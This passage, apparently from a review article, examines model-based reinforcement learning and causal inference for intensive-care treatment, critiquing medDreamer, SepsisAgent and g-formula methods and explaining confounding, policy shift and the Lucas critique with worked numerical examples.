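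This ceiling can be uselessly high. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.02 and a perfect reward model, it is 198, although no return can exceed 100. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) trace the excess to the usual proof, which adds another 2% of misassigned probability at every step, even after the total passes 100%. They instead track the share of probability that is still correctly assigned, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps, and this lowers the ceiling to 66 in the same example. They also construct a case in which the error is exactly as large as their bound, so no general bound can be lower.

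In sepsis, for example, a three-day rollout with four-hour steps has 18 steps. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of departing from the true process. The chance of no departure is then 0.98¹⁸, or about 70%, so up to about 30% of rollouts have departed by the end. If the return is survival at three days, the predicted survival rate could be wrong by up to about 30 percentage points. This is the worst case, because a rollout that has departed may still end in the right outcome, and errors in opposite directions may cancel.

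Planning makes a model's errors more harmful because it favours treatments that the model overrates. Lobel and Parr show that the policy that looks best in the model can fall short of the truly best policy by up to twice the ceiling on the error in a policy's estimated value, because the model may both undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one it recommends.

Jiang (2024) argues in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that compounding is blamed too much. The squared term arises partly because the total reward, and so the possible error in it, also grows with the horizon. As a share of the maximum return, the error grows only in proportion to the horizon, and many model-free methods do no better. But this guarantee requires δ to be small in the situations the new policy would produce, and the usual way of training neural models does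 not ensure that.

Many of these models predict a single next state and are trained to minimize squared error. Suppose that after receiving fluid, half the patients in a given state have a blood pressure of 80 and the other half fall to 50. The model minimizes its squared error by predicting 65, which is wrong for every patient, and then uses 65 to predict the next state. Jiang shows that squared error is a reasonable target if nearly identical states have nearly identical values. That may hold for moderate changes in glucose, but it is doubtful for a patient close to collapse.

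*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that, because the error bound cannot be tightened, progress has to come from training models differently. A second version of the lemma, described in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, adds a penalty for the distance between the new policy and the one that produced the data. The combined error still grows with the square of the horizon, so some methods take another approach and limit rollouts to fewer than 10 steps.

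Measured errors on patient data grow more slowly than in the worst case. Kan and colleagues tested five models on laboratory values in MIMIC-IV. As the forecast lengthened from 6 to 96 hours, normalized error rose from 0.41 to 0.50 for their own model, PatientWM, and from 0.42 to 0.57 for medDreamer. These forecasts used the treatments that patients actually received. The errors could well be larger under a new policy, and average error over laboratory values is a poor measure of how well a model predicts rare, fatal deterioration.

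### Practising on imagined patients: medDreamer

A planner that runs a new search for each patient is slow if the model is large. The alternative is to train a policy in advance on imagined rollouts. In each rollout, the policy picks the treatments and the model supplies the next states and rewards for a fixed number of steps. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the return from any state, including rewards after the last imagined step. Training makes a treatment more likely if it led to a better return than the critic estimated.

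Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to intensive care in *medDreamer*, adapting Dreamer, a method others had developed for games and robotics. Their sepsis data covered 21,233 adults in MIMIC-IV, from 24 hours before diagnosis to 48 hours after. The model used 40 measurements and the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

The model first combines the measurements with the time since staff last took each one, and computes how pairs of measurements interact. A recurrent network then produces two versions of the patient's internal (or latent) state, one using the new measurements and the other using only the previous state and treatment. Training makes the two versions similar, so that the model can use the second to simulate a future for which it has no measurements. Other networks predict the measurements, whether the record continues, and the reward. The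 reward depends on changes in lactate and in SOFA, a score of organ failure, with a large bonus for survival and an equal penalty for death.

Xu and colleagues trained the policy in two phases:

- In phase 1, it learned from 50 steps of a real patient's record followed by 10 imagined steps, to keep it close to clinical practice.
- In phase 2, it learned only from imagined rollouts of 15 steps, which started from states in the records.

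The medDreamer paper reports that sepsis mortality falls by 11.19 percentage points compared with clinicians, but its table lists 23.44% for clinicians and 14.25% for medDreamer, a difference of 9.19 points. For a second task, ventilator settings in the eICU database, the reported fall of 5.83 points matches the table. The sepsis confidence interval also contains an error. It is 14.6% to 17.5% in the table but 14.6% to 15.7% in the text, and neither range includes 14.25%.

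More importantly, the 14.25% mortality was estimated, not observed. Xu and colleagues plotted the mortality of recorded patients against the expected return of the treatments their clinicians chose, then read off the mortality at the average expected return of medDreamer's recommendations. This assumes that expected return is related to mortality in the same way in both cases. Among recorded patients, a high return may simply indicate a mild illness. For medDreamer, it may indicate better treatment, or that the model overestimates the return of its own recommendations.

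In the worked example above, with a 2% error per step, the upper bound on the error after 18 steps is 30 points, more than three times the claimed benefit. Lowering the bound below 9 points would require an error of about 0.5% per step. Xu and colleagues checked their model by comparing reconstructed blood pressures with the recorded ones, which is easier than forecasting because the reconstruction can use the measurements. When Kan and colleagues rebuilt medDreamer, it ranked patients by risk hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51 on seven outcomes in MIMIC-III. They gave it different inputs and used six-hour steps, so their result may understate the original's performance.

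Xu and colleagues also varied the number of imagined steps in phase 1. The table shows two off-policy estimates of the policy's value, both based on reweighting recorded patients.

| Version of medDreamer | First estimate (WPDIS) | Second estimate (CWPDIS) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 imagined steps | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 10 imagined steps | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 30 imagined steps | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 50 imagined steps | 0.24 | 0.17 |
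| Phase 1 only | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Phase 2 only | 0.27 | 0.19 |

Ten steps did better than 30 or 50, as expected if errors accumulate. But 50 steps did slightly better than 30, and without confidence intervals it is hard to know how much of this is chance. The last two rows are a bigger problem for the design, because Phase 2 alone scored exactly as well as the full method. On these estimates, the phase meant to anchor the policy in real practice added nothing, though it may still make the policy safer, which these scores do not measure.

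### A language model with a simulator: SepsisAgent

Large language models are trained on the sepsis guidelines, but Mu and colleagues found that general-purpose ones fail to update a patient's condition consistently after treatment. An obvious solution is to simulate the patient with a separate dynamics model that the language model can query.

In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a language model test treatments in a learned patient simulator before prescribing. They extracted 20,092 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, divided them into four-hour steps with 42 variables, and trained a recurrent network to predict the next state and the risk of death within 90 days. At each step, the language model proposed up to three treatments, received the simulated result of each, and either tried others or prescribed.

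Wu and colleagues first gave the simulator to three general-purpose language models that had no special training and have since been superseded. They tested the models on 725 held-out patients, sometimes adding a short summary of the guidelines. The table shows two estimates of each policy's value. The doubly robust estimate combines reweighted patient records with a learned value function, while weighted importance sampling uses only the reweighted records. The clinicians scored 5.06 on the first estimate and 5.27 on the second.

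| Language model | Estimate | Alone | With simulator | With simulator and guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Doubly robust | 6.13 | 7.61 | 7.31 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Weighted | 6.59 | 6.69 | 5.21 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Doubly robust | 8.17 | 4.05 | 4.49 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Weighted | 9.09 | 10.01 | 7.78 |
| o3 | Doubly robust | 8.32 | 8.78 | 9.46 |
| o3 | Weighted | 9.17 | 9.98 | 10.27 |

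Access to the simulator alone raised GPT-4.1-mini's value by about a quarter and halved Gemini-3-Flash's, according to the doubly robust estimate. Wu and colleagues conclude that a language model has to learn how to use a simulator. That seems plausible, but the weighted estimate for Gemini-3-Flash rose from 9.09 to 10.01. Because the two estimates moved in opposite directions, the halving may reflect the choice of estimator as much as the quality of the treatment.

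The paper's explanation for the failures is better supported. It argues that untrained language models are greedy, meaning they choose treatments that bring improvement in the next simulated step, such as a quick rise in blood pressure, without accounting for later harm from too much fluid or vasopressor. Four people with training in emergency medicine, two of them doctors, checked the failures in a sample of 241 patients. With the simulator, the three language models gave overdoses in 7.1% to 10.3% of cases, with an overdose defined as a high vasopressor dose for a patient whose mean arterial pressure is already above 95 mm Hg.

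The remedy was to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in three stages:

1. It learned from about 100,000 examples to predict death in hospital and the need for vasopressors within 24 hours, and to recommend a single treatment. GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations in these examples.
2. It imitated about 1,000 worked cases of proposing, simulating and refining, each of which ended with the treatment the clinician had chosen.
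3. It practised by reinforcement learning on about 3,000 simulated courses of treatment. Survival earned 15 points, death cost 15, and breaking a guideline rule cost 10, with smaller adjustments for lactate and organ failure.

Training raised the doubly robust value from 7.79 to 10.01 and the weighted value from 7.34 to 11.14. The first two stages lowered the weighted value to 6.81, so all of its gain came from the third. In the expert-checked sample, 2 of 241 patients (0.8%) were overdosed. Adherence to the guidelines rose from 78% to 98%, as expected, because training rewarded adherence directly. Without access to the simulator, the trained model also predicted better which patients would need vasopressors (its AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.80), which suggests that it had learned something about how patients change.

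SepsisAgent's estimated benefit is suspiciously large. If the evaluation used the same 15-point scale as training, and we ignore the smaller rewards, the clinicians' score of 5.06 corresponds to a mortality of 33%, which matches the actual 90-day mortality in the dataset. SepsisAgent's score of 10.01 would correspond to about 17%. Halving sepsis deaths just by adjusting fluids and vasopressors would be extraordinary, so an error in the estimate is more likely.

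A more accurate simulator did not clearly improve the treatment policy. When Wu and colleagues replaced the simulator's recurrent network with a transformer, the average forecast error fell from 0.316 to 0.292. Two estimates of the policy's value rose, the doubly robust one to 12.06 and the weighted one to 12.10, but a third fell from 23.40 to 22.10.

One published example raises further doubts about the remedy. A 76-year-old man has a mean blood pressure of 70 and a mildly raised lactate of 2.6. SepsisAgent's simulations predict that over the next four hours he will produce 56 mL of urine with a low dose of fluid, 1,719 mL with a medium dose and 679 mL with a very high dose, which looks more like noise than a response to the dose. SepsisAgent chooses the very high dose because it has the best predicted lactate and blood pressure, the same short-term reasoning that Wu and colleagues criticize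 in the untrained models. The next simulated state includes an impossible liver enzyme level of −10.7.

At hour 48, the simulated man has a normal lactate and a mean pressure of 86.5, and SepsisAgent prescribes very high fluid again. His creatinine, a marker of kidney function, has risen from 1.1 to 1.6 mg/dL. A rise of 0.3 within 48 hours is a standard criterion for acute kidney injury, yet SepsisAgent reports no sign of it in its explanation. Neither safety measure would flag the prescription, since the overdose rule covers only vasopressors and the guideline rules set no upper limit on fluid. The low overdose rate is therefore not evidence that SepsisAgent uses fluid safely, although Wu and colleagues also present a case in which it holds back to avoid fluid overload.

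### Can planning improve on past practice?

A simulator learns from the same clinicians' decisions as model-free methods do, so simulating a million patients adds no evidence about norepinephrine beyond what the real patients provided. This is an objection to Xu and colleagues' argument that model-free methods remain tied to what clinicians did, whereas a simulator lets a policy explore alternatives.

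Patient records may contain no direct evidence about a whole recommended course of treatment, but a planner can still use them to find a better one. Suppose half of doctors choose the treatment a new policy recommends at each of 18 decisions. If their choices are independent, only about one patient in 262,000 receives the whole recommended course, and MIMIC-IV has fewer than 95,000 intensive-care stays. The database probably contains no example of the full course but has plenty of data on every step. Jiang explains that a model trained to predict the full distribution of next states needs only this step-by-step coverage. If some doctors manage the first day well and others the third, a planner can combine the two into a course of treatment better than any in the records.

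Combining partial courses of treatment works only if the state includes everything from the first day that matters on the third. Q-learning can also combine them in this way, without a learned model.

The argument for planning is much weaker when a policy recommends treatments that doctors rarely gave. The model then has to extrapolate, and training the policy on more rollouts cannot show whether the extrapolation is correct. Fan and colleagues warn that the model's predictions are not automatically estimates of a treatment's effect. For example, medDreamer uses less fluid than clinicians and more often chooses moderate doses of vasopressor. This could be a real improvement, or it could reflect which patients received those doses in the past, and the model alone is not enough to tell which.

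Comparing a policy with clinicians' decisions also doesn't show whether it would treat patients better. Kan and colleagues had several models rank a small set of candidate treatments by their predicted consequences. When the clinician's choice was in the set, PatientWM ranked it first 75% of the time, compared with 69% for SepsisAgent's model and 47% for medDreamer. But a policy that improves on current practice has to disagree with it somewhere. A planner with a perfect score would only reproduce the clinicians' decisions, while one with a low score could be choosing better or worse treatments.

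## Why an accurate forecast can misjudge treatment

A dynamics model learns from patients whose doctors often chose treatments based partly on how the patients were likely to fare anyway. The model can therefore predict mortality correctly for both treated and untreated patients and still rank treatment and no treatment in the wrong order.

### Two hundred identical records

Suppose 200 patients have identical records, but 100 are severely ill and 100 are mildly ill. Perhaps doctors noticed mottled skin in the severe patients and did not write it down. They treat 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones.

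| | Severe | Mild | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 32 of 80 die (40%) | 1 of 20 dies (5%) | 33 of 100 die (33%) |
| Untreated | 10 of 20 die (50%) | 8 of 80 die (10%) | 18 of 100 die (18%) |

The treatment lowers mortality in both groups, but the records contain only the last column, where treated patients die almost twice as often as untreated patients. If doctors treated all 200 patients, 40 severe and 5 mild patients would die (22.5%). If they treated nobody, 60 would die (30%).

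The mathematical notation for this distinction is p(s′ | s, a) for the outcome among patients who received treatment a, and p(s′ | s, do(a)) for the outcome if someone gave a to every patient in state s. With u for the hidden factor (here, severity), the two are:

p(s′ | s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a, u) p(u | s, a)

p(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σ p(s′ | s, a, u) p(u | s)

Both average the same mortality rates over u, but with different weights. Severe cases make up 80% of treated patients and 50% of all patients.

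The figures of 33% and 18% are exactly right as forecasts. They would stay accurate for new patients as long as the same doctors kept choosing the treatments, so a test on held-out records would reveal no error. But a planner that relied on them would withhold a treatment that prevents deaths.

More data would not correct this error. With 100 treated patients, the 95% confidence interval for their mortality runs from about 24% to 42%. With 100,000, it narrows to 32.7% to 33.3%, but it still estimates the wrong quantity. A better algorithm could not find the error in these records either. A second hospital would produce the same records if its patients really were alike, its doctors chose treatment by tossing a coin, and the treatment raised mortality from 18% to 33%. To tell the two hospitals apart, an analyst needs another variable or an assumption from outside the data.

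### When records do reveal a treatment's effect

Li, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *G-Net*, set out three standard conditions under which a model fitted to records gives the effects of treatment.

*Consistency* means that patients who received a treatment had the same outcome they would have had if they had been assigned it. It fails when one label covers several treatments. If the records list both albumin and salt solution as "fluid", the prediction for 500 mL of fluid is an average over the two, weighted by how often past doctors used each. A hospital that stocks only salt solution may get a different result.

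*Overlap*, or positivity, is the formal version of support. It requires that, for every history that can occur, past doctors had some chance of choosing the treatment the new policy would choose. For example, a patient with kidney failure may have a blood potassium of 7.5 mmol/L, which can stop the heart. Nearly every doctor treats this at once, so the records contain almost nothing about waiting. Li and colleagues note that a model does not need overlap if its predictions extrapolate correctly to combinations of history and treatment outside its training data, but this cannot be confirmed from the same records.

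*No hidden confounding at each step*, or sequential exchangeability, means that at every decision the recorded history includes everything that both influenced the treatment and predicts the outcome. Suppose a family and doctors agree not to escalate care for a dying man, and he dies without receiving a vasopressor. If the dataset leaves out such agreements, the model learns that withholding vasopressors is deadly. This bias makes treatment look better than it is, whereas the bias for the 200 patients made it look worse, so an analyst cannot assume that records understate benefits. Families often reach these agreements several days into a stay, so a dataset may meet the condition on the first day and violate it on the fourth.

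An analyst can check overlap by counting, at least for common histories. No count will show that a confounder is missing.

*Empirical sandwich variance estimator for iterated conditional expectation g-computation* (2023) gives a further condition for records that end early: the end of follow-up must carry no information about the outcome beyond what is in the recorded history. Lu and Nemati's breathing-support records, which stop when a patient goes onto a ventilator, may well violate this. Doctors may start ventilation because a patient looks exhausted, which the chart may not mention. The patients still being followed would then be healthier than their charts suggest.

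### Treatments that change the next decision

Even with complete records, the difficulty remains when treatment continues over several steps. *Estimating Counterfactual Treatment Outcomes over Time Through Adversarially Balanced Representations* (Bica, Jordon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug that doctors prescribe when the white blood cell count is abnormal, after an earlier drug has changed that count. Similarly, blood pressure in septic shock responds to the last dose of norepinephrine, affects the next dose and predicts survival.

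Suppose 1,000 patients receive a higher dose of norepinephrine at noon. By 16:00, 600 have good blood pressure and 400 have low blood pressure. Doctors continue the higher dose in 360 of the patients with low pressure and 120 of those with good pressure. Among the patients who continue, 50% of those with low pressure die, compared with 10% of those with good pressure. What would mortality be if all 1,000 continued?

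The obvious method is to look at the 480 patients who did continue. Of these, 180 + 12 = 192 died, or 40%. But 75% of them had a low pressure at 16:00, compared with 40% of everyone who got the noon dose. The correct calculation uses the pressures that followed the noon dose in all 1,000 patients:

0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%

The error of 14 points arises without any hidden factor, because the later treatment is a clue to the later blood pressure. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2024) point out more generally, in *IGC-Net for conditional average potential outcome estimation over time*, that adjusting for the history up to the first decision is not enough when a plan covers several steps.

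Comparing only patients with the same pressure at 16:00 is fair for the second dose, but it leaves out any benefit the noon dose had through raising the pressure. *Estimating average causal effects from patient trajectories* (2022) gives this as the reason ordinary adjustment fails once earlier treatment has changed the confounders.

The general solution is the *g-formula*, which James Robins published in 1986. For a treatment rule g and a patient with starting history h₀, it is:

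P(y under g | h₀) = Σ p(l₁ | h₀, a₀) p(l₂ | h₁, a₁) … p(y | h_T, a_T), with aₜ = g(hₜ)

Here lₜ is the set of measurements at step t, hₜ is the history up to that point, and y is the outcome. The sum runs over every possible course of measurements. The rule sets the treatments, and each set of measurements depends on what came before.

With dozens of measurements, nobody can calculate this sum exactly, so Li and colleagues approximate it by averaging many random rollouts in which the rule chooses the treatments.

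Rolling out a dynamics model that predicts the full distribution of next states therefore already corrects for recorded confounders that earlier treatment has changed, but not for unrecorded ones. For the 200 patients, the prediction is wrong at the first step, and later predictions build on that error.

Two other methods also give 26%. The first works backwards, as *Doubly-robust causal inference for multi-valued treatment regimes with recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes. The analyst predicts mortality from the history at 16:00 with the higher dose continued, which gives 50% for patients with low pressure and 10% for those with good pressure, and then uses those predictions as the outcome in a model of the noon decision. The second method weights each patient who continued by one divided by the chance of continuing. The 360 patients with low pressure had a 90% chance, so they count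 as 400, with 200 deaths. The 120 with good pressure had a 20% chance, so they count as 600, with 60 deaths. The total is 260 deaths in 1,000 patients.

*From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) compares weighting with the g-formula. The g-formula requires a correct model of every intermediate step, and errors compound in long rollouts. Weighting avoids modelling the course of illness but requires the correct probability of treatment at every step, and it becomes unstable where overlap is poor. For example, a patient whose treatment had a 20% chance at each of five decisions would receive a weight of 1/0.2⁵ = 3,125.

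### Neural networks for treatment effects over time

*Recurrent marginal structural networks*, which Bryan Lim and colleagues introduced in 2018, use weighting. According to *Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction* (2026), one network predicts each treatment from earlier treatments alone, and another predicts it from the full history. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a weight that is usually less extreme than one divided by the second. A third network learns to predict outcomes from the weighted records. The method can evaluate a fixed plan, such as a litre of fluid every hour for three hours, but Li and colleagues point out that it cannot evaluate a rule that responds to the patient, such as a litre in any hour when the pressure is below 65.

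The *counterfactual recurrent network* of Bica and colleagues summarizes the patient's history in such a way that a second network cannot tell from the summary which treatment came next. Training minimizes

outcome error − λ × treatment-prediction error

where λ sets how much weight the second goal gets. If the summary is unrelated to treatment, the reasoning goes, the confounding is gone. The difficulty is that severity predicts both treatment and death. A summary stripped of everything that predicts treatment may have lost much of what predicts death.

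*G-Net* uses the g-formula to simulate a patient forward under any treatment rule, with recurrent networks predicting the measurements at each step. To vary the simulations, it adds errors drawn at random from those it made on held-out patients. This assumes that its errors are equally large for every patient history, which is unlikely to hold for a patient close to collapse.

Hess and colleagues argue that balanced summaries cannot work over several steps. The counterfactual recurrent network and the Causal Transformer, a similar model from 2022, estimate the outcome among patients who happened to receive the planned treatments. That estimate corresponds to the 40% above, and no amount of data will bring it to 26%.

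Huang, Meng and colleagues (2024) also found evidence against balancing in *An Empirical Examination of Balancing Strategy for Counterfactual Estimation on Time Series*. They trained each of the two models with and without balancing on simulated tumours. The table shows the root mean squared error of the predictions under the strongest confounding they tried, given as the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

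| Model | Steps ahead | With balancing | Without balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Transformer | 1 | 5.75 ± 1.71 | 4.40 ± 0.96 |
| Causal Transformer | 5 | 7.49 ± 2.83 | 5.08 ± 1.74 |
| Counterfactual recurrent network | 1 | 4.96 ± 0.35 | 4.71 ± 0.39 |
| Counterfactual recurrent network | 5 | 7.33 ± 3.21 | 7.73 ± 2.09 |

The runs vary so much that the table is only weak evidence that balancing does harm, but it shows no consistent benefit. Bica and colleagues had reported that balancing cut the one-step error by 48% at the same confounding strength. Huang and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the original measurements from the Causal Transformer's summaries. Under strong confounding, they succeeded with the unbalanced version but not with the balanced one, which fits the suspicion that balancing discards useful information.

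*CAETC* (Nguyen, Robles-Granda and Varshney, 2026) still uses balancing. It trains a summary of the patient's history that does not predict treatment, but makes the summary partly invertible so that it should retain more of the history. It reports clear improvements over existing methods. Retaining more information does not by itself answer the objection of Hess and colleagues, which is about the quantity such models estimate.

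Other successors build on the g-formula. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *G-Transformer*, replaced G-Net's recurrent networks with transformers. IGC-Net, by Hess and colleagues, works backwards instead of simulating, so it only has to learn an average at each step, not the joint distribution of all future measurements. *DeepBlip* (2025) warns that an error in one layer of such nested calculations spreads to the others. A doubly robust approach from 2026 combines backward regression with weighting, so a mistake in one need not spoil the estimate. All these methods still assume that the records contain every confounder.

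### Tests on simulated patients

Real records show only the outcome of the treatment a patient received, so researchers test these models on simulated patients, whose outcomes they can generate under any treatment.

The most common test simulates lung tumours under chemotherapy and radiotherapy. The chance of each treatment depends on the tumour's average diameter over the past 15 days, and a parameter γ sets how strongly. At γ = 0 the chance is always 50%. At γ = 10 it is over 99% for the largest tumours and under 1% for the smallest. Raising γ mainly reduces overlap, meaning that tumours of similar size less often receive different treatments. Papers describe γ as the strength of confounding, but raising it adds no hidden confounding because the tumour's size is always in the data.

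Bica and colleagues also tested their model on choosing between chemotherapy and radiotherapy, a task closer to its intended use, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time. With γ = 5, the model chose the better treatment for 83% of patients at three steps ahead and 71% at seven, compared with 75% and 69% for the recurrent marginal structural network.

Li and colleagues tested G-Net on fluid and vasopressor treatment using CVSim, a simulator of the heart and circulation. They trained it on 10,000 simulated patients under one treatment rule, then had it predict what would happen to new patients who switched to a different rule halfway through. It estimated average blood pressures and flows well, but its ranges for individual patients were too narrow, and those meant to contain the true value half the time did so less often. Li and colleagues also state that the simulated data include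 everything that influenced treatment, so the test guarantees the condition that is most likely to fail in a hospital.

Papers rank the methods differently. Xiong and colleagues found that G-Transformer had the lowest overall error in three of four tumour tests. In Hess and colleagues' tumour tests, G-Transformer had the highest error of seven methods at both γ = 10 and γ = 20, and their own IGC-Net had the lowest. Hess and colleagues also simulated outcomes for real intensive-care patients with 25 vital signs. With 3,000 training patients and a forecast of six steps, the error was 0.48 for IGC-Net, 0.61 for the Causal Transformer and 1.11 for G-Net. The Causal Transformer did better than G-Net even though it estimates the wrong quantity and G-Net estimates the right one, because a biased method that is easier to fit can be more accurate than a sound one when data are limited.

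These tests can expose a method that fails even when its assumptions hold. They cannot show that the assumptions hold for real patients, and neither can tests on hospital data. Xiong and colleagues applied G-Transformer to 8,934 sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV, but could check its forecasts only under the care that patients received. Its error in that test was 6.99, compared with 7.02 for G-Net. Hess and colleagues had the same limitation with MIMIC-III. The model that predicts 33% and 18% for the 200 patients would pass such a test.

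Xiong and colleagues simulated two alternative fluid strategies. Both gave a litre whenever blood pressure was below 65, unless there were signs of fluid overload, but one stopped at a total of 5 litres. The strategy without a limit led to higher blood pressure and lower creatinine, as clinicians would expect. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a confounded model could produce the same pattern. Xiong and colleagues warn against reading the curves as treatment effects, partly because simulated deaths and discharges change which patients remain in the average. Overlap is also doubtful, because few doctors would give a litre an hour for as long as the pressure stayed low.

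### Using proxies for a hidden factor

*Time Series Deconfounder* (2019), an early attempt to deal with hidden confounders, estimates substitutes for them and adds these to the inputs of a weighting model. More recent work on *proximal causal inference* uses recorded variables that imperfectly reflect the hidden confounders.

Suppose the charts of the 200 patients also contain two such signs. Slow capillary refill, meaning that skin stays pale after someone presses it, occurs in 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones. A high lactate on arrival occurs in 80% and 20%. The analyst knows none of these percentages, because severity is hidden. But the records show that among treated patients with a high lactate, 85.3% have slow refill and 37.9% die. Among treated patients with a normal lactate, 50% have slow refill and 22.5% die. The analyst looks for a score x for patients with slow refill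 and a score y for the rest that reproduce both mortality figures:

0.853x + 0.147y = 37.9

0.5x + 0.5y = 22.5

The solution is about x = 44 and y = 1. These scores average out to the correct mortality for severe patients (0.9 × 44 + 0.1 × 1, or about 40%) and for mild ones (about 5%), but they are not the death rates of the two refill groups. Half of the 200 patients have slow refill, so the average score is 22.5, which is the true mortality if doctors treated everyone. The same steps for untreated patients give 55 and 5, with an average of 30. Researchers call the rule that assigns these scores a *bridge function*.

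The method replaces one assumption with others. Among equally severe patients, refill must be unrelated to lactate and to the choice of treatment, and lactate must not help predict who will die under a given treatment. These are strong assumptions, because doctors look at both signs. The signs must also be informative about severity. If refill were only weakly related to severity, the two equations would be almost the same, and small errors in the data would greatly change the answer.

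*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how Bennett and Kallus extended the idea to sequences of decisions in 2023. In their sepsis simulator, doctors know whether a patient has diabetes, but the analyst's data only sometimes include this. The method uses earlier and current observations as the two proxies. It ranked policies correctly in 82% to 100% of test cases where naive estimators fail.

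Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, apply proxies to model learning. They were not the first to combine the two, since the references of *Candidate-Set Sensitivity of Proximal Pessimistic Policy Selection* (2026) include a 2024 paper by Hong, Qi and Xu on model-based learning for confounded, partially observed processes. In the version by Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, the hidden factor is a patient's risk profile, and the previous and current observations are its proxies. Each step contributes a matrix of weights:

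Wₖ = P(Yₖ | Yₖ₋₁, uₖ)⁻¹ P(Yₖ, yₖ₋₁ | Yₖ₋₂, uₖ₋₁)

Y stands for the observations and u for the treatments. Taking the inverse is equivalent to solving the two equations above. Multiplying these matrices gives the expected reward under a new policy, even though no one has seen the risk profile. The profile has to persist from one step to the next, because if it changed at random every hour, the previous observation would contain no information about it.

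This correction applies only to the reward. The transition model still averages over risk profiles in the proportions that past doctors' choices produced, so it estimates p(s′ | s, a) rather than p(s′ | s, do(a)).

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos tested the models on a synthetic intensive-care task with four patient states, from stable to critical, three treatment intensities, a nine-hour horizon and a hidden profile of low or high risk. They compared the predicted share of patients in each state with the true share. A naive model fitted the first step well, but its error then grew quickly. From the second step on, the model with the proxy correction was consistently more accurate. The correction applies to rewards, so it is not obvious why this model predicted states better. It may be because the method fits rewards and transitions together.

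The resulting policy earned a return about 1.4% higher than the naive one over 1,000 simulated episodes. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos give no confidence interval, so the gain could be partly chance. Their theorem also does not cover this experiment. The proof inverts a matrix that links the previous observation to the full state (the observed state together with the risk profile), but the test has four possible observations and eight full states, so the matrix is not square and has no inverse. The same mismatch arises whenever the hidden factor can take more than one value. Using several past observations as proxies might repair the proof.

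## What happens to the model when treatment policy changes

Suppose the hospital with the 200 identical records adopts the uncorrected model. The model predicts 33% mortality with treatment and 18% without, so it recommends treating nobody. If the doctors follow this advice, 60 of the next 200 patients (30%), again half severe and half mild, die, compared with 51 (25.5%) under the doctors' earlier treatment decisions.

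That is nine more deaths than before and 24 more than the model predicted, even though the model had been accurate on every set of held-out records. *Policy shift* is the change in the data, and in the relationships within the data, that results when a new rule determines treatment.

### When the argument holds

The general argument that a policy change makes a model unreliable has three premises, each with exceptions. Researchers fit the model to data collected under one treatment policy, using the model to choose treatments creates a different policy, and relations that depended on the old policy then no longer hold.

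Hospital records nearly always reflect past treatment habits, unlike data from a randomised trial, where chance decides who gets the treatment and the groups are alike on average. A database such as MIMIC-IV contains a mix of habits rather than one policy, which helps a model learn treatment effects if similar patients received different treatments for reasons unrelated to their prognosis.

The model changes treatment policy only if clinicians follow advice that differs from what they would have done without it. Suppose the doctors had ignored the model for the 80 severe patients they would normally treat, and followed it only for the 20 mild ones. Then 52 patients would have died instead of 60, and mortality would have risen only to 26%.

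Whether a relation fails under the new policy depends on how much of it came from the doctors' choices. Bayes' rule shows where those choices enter the model:

p(u | s, a) = π(a | s, u) p(u | s) / Σ π(a | s, u′) p(u′ | s)

Here u is the hidden severity, and π(a | s, u) is the chance that doctors choose treatment a for a patient of that severity. The sum runs over the possible severities u′. Under the old policy, doctors left 20% of severe patients and 80% of mild ones untreated, so severe cases made up 20% of the untreated group. Under the new policy, nobody gets treatment, and severe cases make up 50% of the untreated group. The death rates for untreated severe and mild patients are still 50% and 10%, but the average death rate in the untreated group rises from 18% to 30%.

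A drug's direct effect is more stable than an association created by doctors' decisions. Norepinephrine narrows blood vessels regardless of who orders it or why, so its effect on blood pressure should mostly stay the same when the treatment policy changes. The average effect will still change if the new policy gives the drug to different patients or at unfamiliar doses. By contrast, the link between ordering a test and dying exists only because doctors order tests when they are worried, so it can disappear as soon as a hospital changes its ordering rules.

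### The Lucas critique

Economists have a general version of this argument, the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, criticized the practice of comparing government policies by simulating them in a model with fixed parameters θ. He argued that these parameters depend on the policy in force:

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ(λ), εₜ)

The state of the economy is y, the government's actions are x, λ describes the rule behind those actions, and ε is a random shock. One of Lucas's examples is the relation between inflation and output. When prices rise unexpectedly, businesses partly mistake the general rise for stronger demand for their own goods and produce more. As long as average inflation stays constant, the trade-off between inflation and output is stable in the data. But if a government raises inflation permanently to exploit the trade-off, businesses come to expect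 the higher inflation and the extra output disappears.

Lucas concluded that policy comparisons made with such models are "invalid regardless of the performance of these models over the sample period". He did not dispute that the models forecast well. Forecasters kept them accurate by refitting them often and giving little weight to old data, which helps predict the next few quarters but not the effects of a new policy.

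Lucas's critique applies only partly to medicine. The parameters he describes change because people anticipate what the government will do. A patient's physiology does not change in anticipation of hospital policy, but the behavior of staff does. For example, nurses who know that an alarm will alert them to low blood pressure may check on patients less often. The critique therefore applies strongly to relations that depend on people's decisions and only weakly to pharmacology.

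### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

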